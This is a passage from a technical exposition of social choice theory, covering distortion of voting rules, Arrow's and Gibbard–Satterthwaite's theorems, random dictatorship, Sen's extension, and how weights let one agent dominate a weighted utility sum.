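Nitzan and Nitzan (2024), in *Balancing democracy*, treat respect for majorities and respect for strength of preference as equally important, and estimate how badly different rules violate them. They look at pairs of options on which majority rule and the Borda count disagree. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but y has more Borda points. Let N(x,y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y, and B(x) the number of Borda points for x. The two costs are:

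Cost of majority rule = [B(y) − B(x)] / B(y)

Cost of the Borda count = [N(x,y) − N(y,x)] / N(x,y)

Suppose two of three voters prefer x to y, but x has 2 points and y has 3. Majority rule then has a loss of 1/3 and the Borda count has a loss of 1/2, so majority rule is the better choice for that pair.

Nitzan and Nitzan simulated 100,000 sets of voters for each combination of group size and number of options, with 3 to 10,001 voters and 3 to 10 options. They drew each voter's utilities at random and turned them into rankings. Majority rule had a lower average cost than the Borda count in every combination. The difference ranged from 0.001, with 10,001 voters and three options, to 0.34, with three voters and ten options.

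They then compared majority rule with plurality, using first-place votes in place of Borda points, and found that plurality had the lower average cost. This result seems to depend largely on how they measure cost. Suppose one of seven voters ranks y first, nobody ranks x first, and the other six all prefer x to y. Plurality places y above x by one vote to none, so following the majority has a cost of (1 − 0)/1 = 1. Following plurality has a lower cost, (6 − 1)/6 or about 0.83, even though six of the seven voters prefer x. Whenever the majority's option has no first-place votes, majority rule receives the highest possible cost.

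Neither comparison measures strength of preference directly. The simulated voters had utilities, but the cost formulas don't use them.

### Distortion

Computer scientists have studied how much total utility a group can lose by using rankings alone. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible value of

(total utility of the best option) / (total utility of the winner)

over all rankings and all utilities that fit them. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the idea in 2006. Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities are at least zero and add up to 1. Otherwise one voter's stake could be a million times everyone else's, and the possible loss would have no limit.

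With two options and each voter's utilities summing to 1, majority rule has a distortion of 3, meaning that the losing option's total utility can be up to three times the winner's. Suppose 501 voters give both options a utility of about 1/2 but slightly prefer A, while 500 give 1 to B and 0 to A. A wins with a total of about 250, although B's total is about 750. The ratio cannot exceed 3, because at least half the voters give the winner at least 1/2. No other rule that always names a single winner can guarantee a lower ratio, because when two voters disagree, the one whose favourite wins may be almost indifferent while the other cares a great deal, which again gives a ratio of 3.

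Electing a majority winner can lose a lot of utility when there are many options, but the loss has a limit if each voter's utilities are nonnegative and sum to 1. Suppose there are m options and more than half the voters rank A first. Each of these voters gives A at least 1/m and gives no rival more than A. The other voters give a rival at most 1 each. The best option's total utility is therefore less than m + 1 times A's.

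Condorcet winners offer no such guarantee. Suppose three voters rank four options in the orders ABCD, CBDA and DBAC. B beats every other option by two votes to one, and also wins the Borda count with 6 points to 4 for each of the others. If each voter cares only about their first choice, B has a total utility of zero. The distortion of the Borda count is therefore unbounded, as *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) explains. The same is true of Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head votes.

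Plurality does better by this standard. Its distortion grows in proportion to m², the slowest growth possible for a rule that doesn't use chance. With ten options and 1,000 voters, an option can win with just over 100 first places. If those voters value all ten options almost equally, the winner's total is about 10, while a rival that most other voters like almost as much as their favourite can total about 500.

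A rule that chooses its winner by lottery can reduce the growth rate to √m. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) give a faster way to find the best lottery for a particular set of rankings. They also calculate exact distortions for a family of lottery rules with up to five options. These distortions are much lower than the general formulas suggest, and comparing them sometimes leads to a different choice of rule.

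Another approach, from Kahng, Latifian and Shah's *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, lets voters mark a gap in their ranking to show that the lower option is worth at most a fraction α of the one above. Rules that ignore these marks can do much worse than rules that use them. But if every voter strongly prefers their first choice to their second, plurality does well without the marks. Its distortion is then of order α²m² + 1, which stays bounded if α is about 1/m or less.

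Metric distortion replaces utilities with distances. Voters and options occupy points in an unknown space, and each voter prefers nearer options. The aim is to keep the average distance to the winner small. This rules out the extreme case above, because two options that are both close to a voter must be close to each other. A Condorcet winner has a distortion of at most 3, which is the best possible guarantee for a rule that doesn't use chance. For rules that do, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) achieve 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, and earlier work had shown that no rule can do better than 2.11264. According to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), the best possible figure rises to 3 if a rule uses only the share of voters on each side of every pair, and to 4 if it uses only which side has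 the majority.

All these results assume that voters rank the options without error. Alipour and Goyal instead suppose that a voter with utilities between 0 and 1 ranks X above Z with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the voter's utility for X minus their utility for Z, and a higher β means fewer errors. If β is 5, a voter with a margin of 0.1 ranks the better option higher only 62% of the time, while one with a margin of 1 does so more than 99% of the time. Mild preferences therefore partly cancel out in a large electorate, and the vote count reflects strength of preference even though no ballot records it. With β at 5, the Borda count and Copeland's rule both have a distortion of at most about 5.1, however many options there are. Plurality's distortion still grows with the number of options, up to a limit that depends on β.

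## What counts as a dictator, and which theorems force one

Writers on voting use "dictator" for several kinds of agent, which differ in how much of the decision they control and in how many profiles they control it. A profile lists every agent's preferences or ballot.

- An Arrow dictator prevails on every pair of options in every profile. Whenever it strictly prefers A to B, the group's ranking puts A above B.
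- The dictator of a voting rule sees its favourite option win in every profile. Ma, Meir and Parkes, in *Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities*, use this definition, which suits rules that name a winner without ranking the other options.
- A random dictator is an agent whom the group picks by lot and whose favourite then wins. Each agent's chance of selection is fixed in advance and does not depend on the ballots.
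- A pivotal agent decides one particular profile. The group would have chosen differently if that agent alone had changed its ballot.

Agent 5 was pivotal in the earlier two-plan example. Several agents can be pivotal at once. In a three-to-two vote, each of the three winners is pivotal, because the result would reverse if any one of them switched sides. A rule can have only one dictator, however, because two might want different things.

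An anonymous rule, which treats all agents alike, can have neither an Arrow dictator nor a voting-rule dictator. Suppose agent 1 is a dictator whose favourite is A, and agent 2's favourite is B. The group must choose A. If the two agents exchange ballots, agent 1's favourite becomes B, so the group must choose B. But anonymity requires the result to stay the same. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe anonymity as a stronger version of Arrow's ban on dictators. The earlier rule that counts one of five ballots twice has no dictator but is not anonymous.

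An unweighted sum of utilities is anonymous because exchanging two agents' utilities, as in the earlier test with agents 1 and 5, never changes the totals. It is therefore never a dictatorship in the formal sense, however lopsided a particular result, provided that the exchanged profile could occur. If agent 5's stake exceeded everyone else's combined stake in every profile the group could face, agent 5 would meet Arrow's definition of a dictator on that limited set of profiles.

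### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that turn the agents' rankings into a group ranking, which must be complete and transitive. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, lists four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a group ranking for every possible profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every agent ranks A and B the same way in two profiles, the group does too.
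- Pareto: if every agent strictly prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: no agent is an Arrow dictator.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and two or more agents, but finitely many. Any rule that meets the first three therefore has a dictator.

Familiar rules violate different conditions. Majority rule violates unrestricted domain, because majority preferences can form a cycle. A rule that always returns the same ranking violates the Pareto condition. The Borda count violates independence. In the earlier election where three voters ranked A, B, C and two ranked B, C, A, option B had 7 points and A had 6. If the two voters move C to the bottom of their ballots, every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before, but A now has 8 points and B has 7.

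One standard proof of Arrow's theorem looks for sets of agents who always get their way when they agree. It has two steps.

The first step shows that a set of agents with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose the group prefers A to B whenever all the members of a set G do and everyone else prefers B to A. Take a profile in which the members of G rank A above B and B above C, and everyone else ranks B above both A and C. The group prefers A to B by assumption and B to C by the Pareto condition, so by transitivity it prefers A to C. The agents outside G may rank A and C either way, and by independence the group's preference between A and C depends only on how the agents rank those two. The group therefore prefers A to C whenever all the members of G do. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs, so G is decisive, meaning that it prevails on any pair on which its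 members agree.

The second step shrinks the decisive set. By the Pareto condition, the whole group is decisive. Take any decisive set with at least two members, split it into G₁ and G₂, and consider this profile:

| Agents | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| G₁ | A, B, C |
| G₂ | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

G₁ and G₂ both prefer B to C, so the group does too. If the group also prefers A to C, then G₁ has prevailed against everyone else, and by the first step G₁ is decisive. Otherwise the group finds C at least as good as A. It must then prefer B to A, which only G₂ does, so G₂ is decisive. Either way, a smaller set is decisive, and repeating this step eventually leaves a single agent, who is the dictator.

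Arrow did not need to assume that the rule treats the options alike. A lemma in *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) derives this property, for strict rankings, from unanimity and independence. Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that weakening the Pareto condition allows only two new kinds of rule, those under which the group is always indifferent and those with an inverse dictator, whose preferences the group always reverses.

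Giving up transitivity usually leaves some milder concentration of power, but Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, found an exception for groups that can mix options, for example by dividing a budget. They allow both agents and the group to have cyclic preferences over mixtures. Each agent prefers the mixture that is more likely to give the better option when one option is drawn at random from each. Exactly one anonymous rule then satisfies versions of Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions. In their example, 100 delegates prefer budget A to B by 70 to 30, B to C by 55 to 45, and C to A by 55 to 45. The rule chooses a mixture of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. When one option beats every other in two-way votes, the rule chooses that option, so it satisfies the majority criterion.

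### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem takes the agents' rankings as given. A second theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, concerns agents who may misreport them. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states it for any rule that uses rankings to choose a single winner without chance. At least one of the following must hold:

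- In some profile, an agent can gain by misreporting its ranking.
- Some agent always gets its favourite among the options that can win.
- No more than two options can ever win.

Under plurality, a voter can sometimes get a better result by voting dishonestly. Suppose three voters rank A first, three rank B first, and the seventh ranks C first, B second and A last. If ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet, A wins when the seventh voter votes honestly for C. If the seventh voter votes for B instead, B wins, and that voter gets their second choice rather than their last. With only two options, majority rule has no dictator and no voter can gain by voting dishonestly, so the theorem applies only to votes with at least three options.

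The result can be derived from Arrow's theorem. We can construct a group ranking from any strategyproof rule that can elect any of three or more options. To compare A with B, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each agent's order of the two, and see which one wins. Strategyproofness ensures that the ranking is transitive and meets Arrow's independence and Pareto conditions. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking therefore has a dictator, and that agent's favourite always wins under the original rule.

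Payments can make honesty the best strategy for every agent without making anyone a dictator, if each agent's utility is the value it places on the chosen option minus the money it pays. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the option with the highest total value wins, and each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others. If the points in the earlier two-plan example were sums of money, agent 5 would pay 4, because the other four agents would get a total of 24 under plan A but only 20 under plan B.

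Whether payments allow an escape from dictatorship depends on how agents value money. Ma and colleagues let each agent's utility be any continuous, decreasing function of its payment. They consider rules that never pay agents and that choose a unanimous favourite without charging anyone. For two agents and at least three options, they prove that every such rule that is strategyproof and deterministic is a dictatorship.

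### Random dictatorship

In a 1977 paper, Gibbard examined whether chance could also help. He studied rules that use agents' strict rankings to give each option a probability of winning. Such a rule is strategyproof if no agent can raise its expected utility by misreporting its ranking, for any utilities consistent with its true ranking.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules of two kinds: those that depend on at most one ballot, and those that can elect only two particular options. One simple example is to draw a ballot at random and elect its first choice. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them, but the draw may leave out an option that everyone ranks first.

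Suppose there are at least three options and the rule must elect any option that all agents rank first. Only random dictatorships then remain. If agent i's chance of selection is βᵢ, the probability that option x wins is

P(x) = the sum of βᵢ over all agents i who rank x first.

*Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends this result to rules whose lotteries select a set of options instead of a single winner. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, notes that requiring anonymity leaves only one rule, the uniform random dictatorship, which picks each of the n agents as dictator with probability 1/n.

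The uniform random dictatorship is fair to the agents but violates the majority criterion. If 51 of 100 agents rank A first, A wins only 51% of the time. If 99 agents rank A first, the other agent has a 1% chance of overriding them.

Random dictatorship can also miss a good compromise. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite among 1,001 options and all rank the remaining option second. Random dictatorship never picks that option. Similarly, suppose two agents have different favourites, and each values their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and a third option at 0.9. If each is equally likely to be the dictator, each has an expected utility of 0.5, while the third option would give both 0.9. Gibbard showed that if a strategyproof rule never picks a lottery when another would be better for everyone,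 it must be an ordinary dictatorship.

Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that a rule cannot avoid random dictatorship by asking agents for cardinal utilities and letting the winning probabilities respond to how much each agent likes a compromise. Suppose there are at least three options, each agent has a single favourite, and the rule uses utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 to set the probabilities. If the rule is strategyproof and always elects a unanimous favourite, it must be a random dictatorship.

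Dutta and colleagues give a shorter proof, which begins with two agents. Suppose agent 1's favourite is A, and agent 2's is B but agent 2 likes A almost as much. Agent 2 could guarantee A by reporting it as their favourite. An honest report must be at least as good for agent 2, so nearly all the probability must go to A and B. The proof then shows that agent 1's share of the probability is the same for any two favourites, whatever the agents' other utilities, because any variation would give someone a reason to misreport. The proof extends to larger groups by treating two agents as one and adding agents one at a time. In a 2008 erratum to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, Dutta, Peters and Sen repaired a step that had exchanged the order of two limits without justification.

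Hylland's theorem depends on allowing an agent's utilities for two options to differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Dutta and colleagues construct another strategyproof rule for agents whose utilities for any two options are either equal or at least a fixed amount apart. As that amount shrinks to zero, any convergent sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship.

The theorems also need adjusting when agents can be indifferent between their top options. Gibbard gives the example of a serial dictatorship, in which a "prime henchman" chooses among the options that the dictator likes best. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, cites results by Hylland and Shasikanta Nandeibam showing that the only reasonable strategyproof rules in this setting are still weak forms of random dictatorship.

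Lederer relaxes strategyproofness instead, requiring it only for agents with certain utilities. One of his rules elects any option that more than half the agents rank first, and otherwise draws at random, with equal chances, from all the options that anyone ranks first. Suppose two of five agents rank A first, two rank B first, and the fifth ranks C, B, A with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃. An honest ballot gives the fifth agent an expected utility of (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3, while voting for B gives u₂. Honesty is at least as good when

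u₁ − u₂ ≥ u₂ − u₃.

So with three options, this rule satisfies the majority criterion and is strategyproof for agents who prefer their first choice to their second at least as strongly as they prefer their second to their third. Lederer also shows that no rule of this kind works for agents who barely distinguish their top two options. If the utility gap between an agent's first and second choices may be as small as a twentieth of the gap between the second and third, a strategyproof rule that never elects an option everyone ranks below another cannot guarantee a 60% majority more than a 70% chance of getting its favourite.

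Allowing some inefficiency does not remove much of the dictatorship either. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) considers rules that can elect an option everyone ranks below the same other option. With four options, a strategyproof rule that gives each such option at most a 5% chance of winning must act as a random dictatorship at least 80% of the time.

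### Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Sen showed in 1970 that its conclusion still holds when the rule uses cardinal utilities, if we cannot compare utilities between agents.

Sen's version keeps Arrow's four conditions but applies them to rules that take utilities as input. Independence now requires the group's ranking of A and B to depend only on the agents' utilities for A and B. The additional condition, cardinal non-comparability, requires the group's ranking to stay the same if we replace each agent's utilities by

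uᵢ′ = aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ greater than zero,

where aᵢ and bᵢ may differ from agent to agent. As explained earlier, such a change leaves an agent's preferences over lotteries as they were. With at least three options, the theorem is that every rule meeting unrestricted domain, independence, Pareto and non-comparability has a dictator.

The proof reduces the problem to Arrow's. Suppose an agent has utilities u(A) and u(B), and we want to turn them into two other numbers, v(A) and v(B), in the same order. We can always do this by choosing

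a = [v(B) − v(A)] / [u(B) − u(A)] and b = v(A) − a × u(A).

The order is the same, so a is positive. (If the agent is indifferent, we set a to 1 and simply shift both numbers.) The earlier example of five agents shows how much this can change:

| | Original A | Original B | Rescaling | New A | New B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 to 4, each | 6 | 5 | 10u − 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.1u + 5 | 5 | 6 |
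| Total | 24 | 30 | | 45 | 6 |

The rescaling makes four weak preferences strong and one strong preference weak, but each agent still ranks A and B in the same order. The sum elects B before the rescaling and A after it, so it violates non-comparability.

If each agent ranks A and B the same way in two profiles, we can rescale each agent's utilities in the first profile so that its utilities for A and B match those in the second. Non-comparability means that this rescaling does not change the group's ranking. Independence means that the group must rank A and B the same way in the rescaled profile as in the second. The group's ranking of A and B therefore depends only on how each agent orders them, so Arrow's theorem applies.

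Rescaling each agent's utilities separately preserves some cardinal information, such as whether an agent's utility gap between A and B is larger than its gap between B and C. As Roberts points out, this information always involves a third option, so independence prevents the group from using it to rank A and B.

Blackorby and Bossert give a version that assumes continuity, meaning that small changes in utility do not cause sudden changes in the group's ranking. The group's ranking must then match one agent's ranking exactly, including any indifference. If we require anonymity instead of continuity, no rule satisfies all the conditions.

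Sen's theorem allows any combination of utilities, whereas an agent's utilities for lotteries must follow the expected-utility formula. Brandl and Brandt describe later work on this restriction. Philippe Mongin proved in 1994 that Sen's result still holds when the options are lotteries. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler had proved a similar result in 1977 for at least four options. Their result uses weaker forms of independence and Pareto, but requires the group's own preferences to fit a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Hylland later removed a continuity assumption from their proof, a result separate from his theorem on random dictatorship.

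### Comparisons that restore the sum

To rule out the rescaling in Sen's proof, the group needs a way to compare utilities between agents. A weighted sum requires comparing differences, such as judging that agent 5 gains more from plan B than agent 1 loses. The multiplier a must then be the same for everyone, because the sum needs a common unit. Each agent may still have its own constant bᵢ, because the sum doesn't need a common zero point.

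Roberts reports a theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that if differences in utility can be compared between people, and Arrow's other conditions hold, the group must rank options by a weighted sum of utilities. Adding anonymity makes the weights equal. If two options have the same total, the group may still use other information to choose between them. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines comparability in a new way, limits the rule to profiles that meet the definition, and finds that the classical case for the utilitarian sum still holds. Keeney's conditions for a weighted sum also rely on interpersonal comparisons.

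A group may be able to tell which of two agents is better off but not which gains more from a change. Blackorby and Bossert show that anonymity, continuity and the Pareto condition then require a "positional dictatorship", which always follows the utility of whoever holds a fixed place in the ranking from best off to worst off.

Such a rule gives power to a position, which different agents may occupy under different options. In the five-agent example, the worst-off agent has 0 under plan A and 5 under plan B, so a rule that follows the worst-off position chooses B. The middle agent has 6 under A and 5 under B, so a rule that follows the middle position chooses A.

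| What the group can compare | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's order of the options | Any increasing function, chosen separately for each agent | Dictatorship |
| Each agent's own differences | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Dictatorship |
| Differences between agents | auᵢ + bᵢ | Weighted sums, or the plain sum with anonymity |
| Levels between agents | The same increasing function for everyone | Positional dictatorship, with anonymity |

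The results in the table require independence and the Pareto condition, and the dictatorship results also require continuity. Normalization avoids a dictator by giving up independence. If we rescale each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the agent's best and worst options set the scale, so a third option can affect how the group ranks A and B.

### Deciding in blocks

Many groups decide in two stages, where districts or committees decide first and their results are then combined. In *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, Mori (2026) examines whether a rule can make the final result independent of how the agents are divided.

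Mori assumes that each block first uses the rule to form a single preference. Every member of the block then adopts that preference, and the whole group applies the same rule again, so larger blocks count for more. Representative consistency, which Christopher Chambers introduced in 2008, requires every division into blocks to give the same result as deciding without blocks.

Majority rule fails this test. Suppose three of five agents prefer A. Put one of them in a block with the two agents who prefer B, and the other two in a second block. The first block chooses B and counts for three, while the second chooses A and counts for two, so B wins.

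Mori proves that no rule satisfies representative consistency, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition together when agents have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences over lotteries and there are at least three options. A similar theorem covers rankings when there are at least four options and no limit on the number of possible agents.

An argument in the paper's first version shows the conflict with three agents and two options. It uses a stronger Pareto condition, under which the group must prefer A if at least one agent does and the others are indifferent. Let agent 1 prefer A, agent 2 prefer B and agent 3 be indifferent.

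1. Put agents 1 and 2 in one block. By anonymity and neutrality, the block is indifferent. Agent 3 is indifferent too, so the group is indifferent.
2. Put agents 1 and 3 in one block instead. This block prefers A, so the second stage has two agents for A and one for B.
3. Divide that second-stage profile again, pairing the agent for B with one of the agents for A. This pair is indifferent and the remaining agent prefers A, so the group prefers A.

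Representative consistency requires the same result each time, which is a contradiction.

The problem is that strength of preference is lost between stages. When agents 1 and 3 form a block, the block's preference for A counts as two full preferences, although one member did not care. The same happens if we add utilities on a 0-to-1 scale and rescale each block's result. If utilities are comparable, a block can instead pass on its members' average utility for each option. In the five-agent example, a block of agents 1 to 4 would report 6 for plan A and 5 for plan B. Multiplying those averages by four and adding agent 5's utilities gives 24 and 30, the same totals as before.

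Mori's theorem does not force a dictatorship. Mori shows that the result depends on anonymity by describing a hierarchical dictatorship, which places all the agents in a fixed order and gives any group the preference of its highest-placed member. That agent determines its own block's preference and then the final result, so the division into blocks makes no difference. The rule also satisfies neutrality and the ordinary Pareto condition. In a committee that lacks the agent placed first overall, the highest-placed member present is the dictator.

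Dropping neutrality instead allows a rule that places all possible preferences in a fixed order and adopts the highest-placed one that any agent holds. This rule is anonymous, so it has no dictator, but a single agent can still override everyone else if their preference is higher in the order than anyone else's.

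## When one agent's weight decides the sum

If a group can compare gains and losses between its members, it can add up weighted utilities without making anyone a dictator. But an agent with a large enough weight will still decide almost every choice. An agent whose utilities are much larger than everyone else's has the same influence, even if the weights are equal.

### Harsanyi's theorem and zero weights

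Harsanyi proved that if a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every agent in it is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities plus a constant.

The group's utility for a lottery can depend only on the agents' expected utilities, because the group is indifferent whenever all the agents are. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each agent's expected utility for the toss is the average of its expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the same is true of the group. The function that turns the agents' utilities into the group's must therefore preserve averages. The same argument works for unequal chances, so the function must also preserve weighted averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

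The theorem permits a weight of 1 for agent 1 and 0 for everyone else, in which case the group adopts agent 1's preferences. Whenever all the agents are indifferent, agent 1 is too, so the group is indifferent, as the theorem requires. The theorem also permits negative weights, which mean that the group counts an agent's gain as a loss.

Stronger versions of the Pareto condition restrict the weights further:

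| What the group must do | Weights allowed |
|---|---|
| Be indifferent if every agent is | Positive, zero or negative |
| Find A at least as good as B if every agent does | Positive or zero |
| Also strictly prefer A if at least one of those agents does | Positive only |

The last condition rules out a weight of zero because an agent with no weight could not break a tie when everyone else was indifferent. It still allows weights of 0.999999 and 0.000001.

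A group that departs slightly from the Pareto condition can also have a dominant agent. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers groups that may prefer B even when every agent finds A at least as good, as long as the group's utility for B exceeds its utility for A by at most ε. The group's utility then differs from some weighted sum by at most ε/2 for any option, so if A leads B by more than ε in that sum, the group still chooses A. Small departures from the Pareto condition can therefore change only close decisions, and an agent whose weight puts its favourite more than ε ahead still decides the outcome.

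### Weight and scale

A larger weight has the same effect as larger utilities, so doubling an agent's utilities and halving its weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Nascimento notes that rescaling the agents' utilities therefore doesn't change which weighted sums are possible for the group.

We cannot tell how much influence an agent has from its weight alone. Suppose agent 1 has a weight of 0.99 and utilities from 0 to 1, while agent 2 has a weight of 0.01 and utilities from 0 to 100. Agent 1 can change an option's total by at most 0.99, but agent 2 can change it by up to 1, so agent 2 has slightly more influence despite its much smaller weight.

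A better measure combines the two. Let rᵢ be the gap between agent i's highest and lowest utilities. Its share of the influence is

wᵢrᵢ / (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ).

In the earlier two-plan example, every agent had the same weight, but the gap was 1 for each of agents 1 to 4 and 10 for agent 5. Agent 5's share was therefore 10/14, or about 71%, and each of the others had about 7%.

If all utilities run from 0 to 1 and the weights sum to 1, an agent's weight equals its share. The calculations below use this convention until the discussion of utility monsters.

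### Keeney's axioms

Keeney's conditions for a weighted sum closely follow Arrow's, but they use cardinal utilities instead of rankings. There are five:

1. The group has at least two members and at least two options, and the rule gives group utilities for every possible combination of individual utilities.
2. If the group prefers A to B, it still does after some agents' utilities for A rise and all other utilities stay the same.
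3. Removing an option leaves the group's utilities for the remaining options the same, apart from a positive affine transformation.
4. For any two options, some combination of individual utilities makes the group prefer the first to the second.
5. No agent is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Keeney first considers options with known consequences. Many rules then satisfy all five conditions. The group's utility must never fall when an agent's utility rises, and it must depend positively on at least two agents. For utilities between 0 and 1, one such rule is

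W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂.

This rule favours balance. It gives 1.25 when both agents have 0.5, but only 1 when one agent has 1 and the other has 0.

When the options are uncertain, Keeney applies the rule to the agents' expected utilities and requires the result to be the group's expected utility. If every agent is indifferent between two uncertain options, each agent's expected utility is the same for both, so the group must be indifferent too. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The second condition rules out negative weights. The fourth and fifth together require at least two positive weights, because with none the group would never prefer one option to another, and with only one it would have a dictator.

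The rule with the extra term u₁u₂ fails here. In Keeney's earlier example, both agents are indifferent between the two coin tosses, but the rule gives an expected group utility of 1.5 to the toss where both agents get the same result and 1 to the toss where only one of them wins.

Sen's theorem shows that cardinal utilities alone do not prevent dictatorship, although Keeney describes replacing rankings with utilities as the only relevant difference between these conditions and Arrow's. Keeney's rule also needs interpersonal comparisons to determine the weights. He says that these comparisons may come from a "benevolent dictator", who need not belong to the group, or from the group itself. If the members set the weights, they must agree on every one, and Keeney accepts that they may fail to do so.

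### Testing the ban on dictators

The requirement of two positive weights does very little to limit an agent's power. Suppose agent 1 has a weight of 0.999 and agent 2 has a weight of 0.001. If agent 1 prefers A by a margin of m and agent 2 prefers B by the largest possible margin, 1, the group chooses B when

0.999m < 0.001, or m < 1/999.

Agent 1 therefore loses some disagreements and is not a dictator. Keeney uses the same argument in his proof. Another agent with any positive weight, however small, can outweigh a would-be dictator whose preference is weak enough.

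Such a defeat would be rare in practice. If we draw each agent's utilities for A and B independently and at random between 0 and 1, agent 1 loses about one disagreement in 1,500. It loses only when it hardly cares about the result. Keeney's condition therefore guarantees agent 2 some influence, but not enough to matter in most decisions.

### How much weight an agent needs

Suppose agent i prefers A to B and has a weight of w. It overrides all the others if its weighted margin for A exceeds their combined weighted margins for B. The others have a combined weight of 1 − w, and none of them can have a margin above 1, so agent i is certain to prevail on this pair when its own margin m satisfies

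wm > 1 − w, or m > (1 − w)/w.

| Agent's weight | Margin that guarantees victory |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None, since even a margin of 1 may only tie |
| 0.6 | More than 0.67 |
| 0.75 | More than 0.33 |
| 0.9 | More than 0.11 |
| 0.99 | More than 0.0101 |
| 0.999 | More than 0.0010 |

An agent with a weight above 1/2 wins every choice between two options when it gives one the highest possible utility and the other the lowest. The number of opponents doesn't matter, because a thousand agents with a combined weight of 0.4 can add no more to an option's total than one agent with that weight.

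An agent becomes an exact dictator if even its smallest possible preference is enough to win. Suppose utilities come in steps of d, so that an agent who is not indifferent has a margin of at least d. The condition for an exact dictator is then

wd > 1 − w, or w > 1/(1 + d).

| Steps in the scale | An exact dictator needs a weight above |
|---|---|
| 1 (only 0 or 1) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
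| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |

An agent above the threshold is a dictator by Arrow's definition for every profile the scale allows. Only the steps in that agent's own scale matter. Finer steps would not help the others, because they can already have the maximum margin of 1.

These thresholds match the earlier ones for a sincere majority under range voting. A scale with steps of d has K = 1/d steps from bottom to top, so 1/(1 + d) equals K/(K + 1). In both cases, one side may prefer its option by the smallest possible margin while the other side prefers its own by the largest. One agent with 92% of the weight is therefore as safe from being outvoted as a group of 92% of the voters with equal weights.

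On a continuous scale, no weight below 1 makes an agent an exact dictator, because its margin can always be small enough to lose. Whether an agent with a weight of 0.999 is a dictator therefore depends on how the group records utilities. If the group rounds them to two decimal places, a dictator needs a weight above about 0.990, so the agent is one. With three decimal places, the threshold is just over 0.999, so the agent is not. For example, if its margin is 0.001 and its opponents' margins are all 1, it loses because its weighted margin is 0.000999 and theirs total 0.001. But rounding to two places would affect only choices on which the agent's margin is very small.

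### Five agents with different weights

In the following examples, agent 5 prefers B and agents 1 to 4 prefer A. The weighted margins decide which option wins.

| Weight of agent 5 | Weight of each other agent | Agent 5's margin | Each other agent's margin | Total for B | Total for A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.24 | A |
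| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.08 | B |
| 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.046 | 0.08 | A |

The first two rows, with equal weights, match the two cases in the original two-plan example. With a weight of 0.6, agent 5 wins whenever its margin is above two thirds, even if the other four all have the strongest possible preference for A. With a weight of 0.92, it wins even with a margin of 0.1, so it is an exact dictator on a scale with steps of 0.1. The others can win only on a finer scale, such as the one in the last row.

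A weight above 1/2 is therefore enough for an agent to dominate some choices. An agent with much less weight can also decide the result when the other agents are nearly indifferent or want different things.

### Capping an agent's weight

Dias and Sarabando (2012), in *A Note on a Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, propose stronger bans on dictatorship that limit how much influence any one agent can have. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) describes one of them, "immunity to imposition of a winner", which requires that no agent can report utilities that guarantee its favourite a strictly higher total than every other option, whatever the other agents report. Dias and Sarabando also propose stricter conditions.

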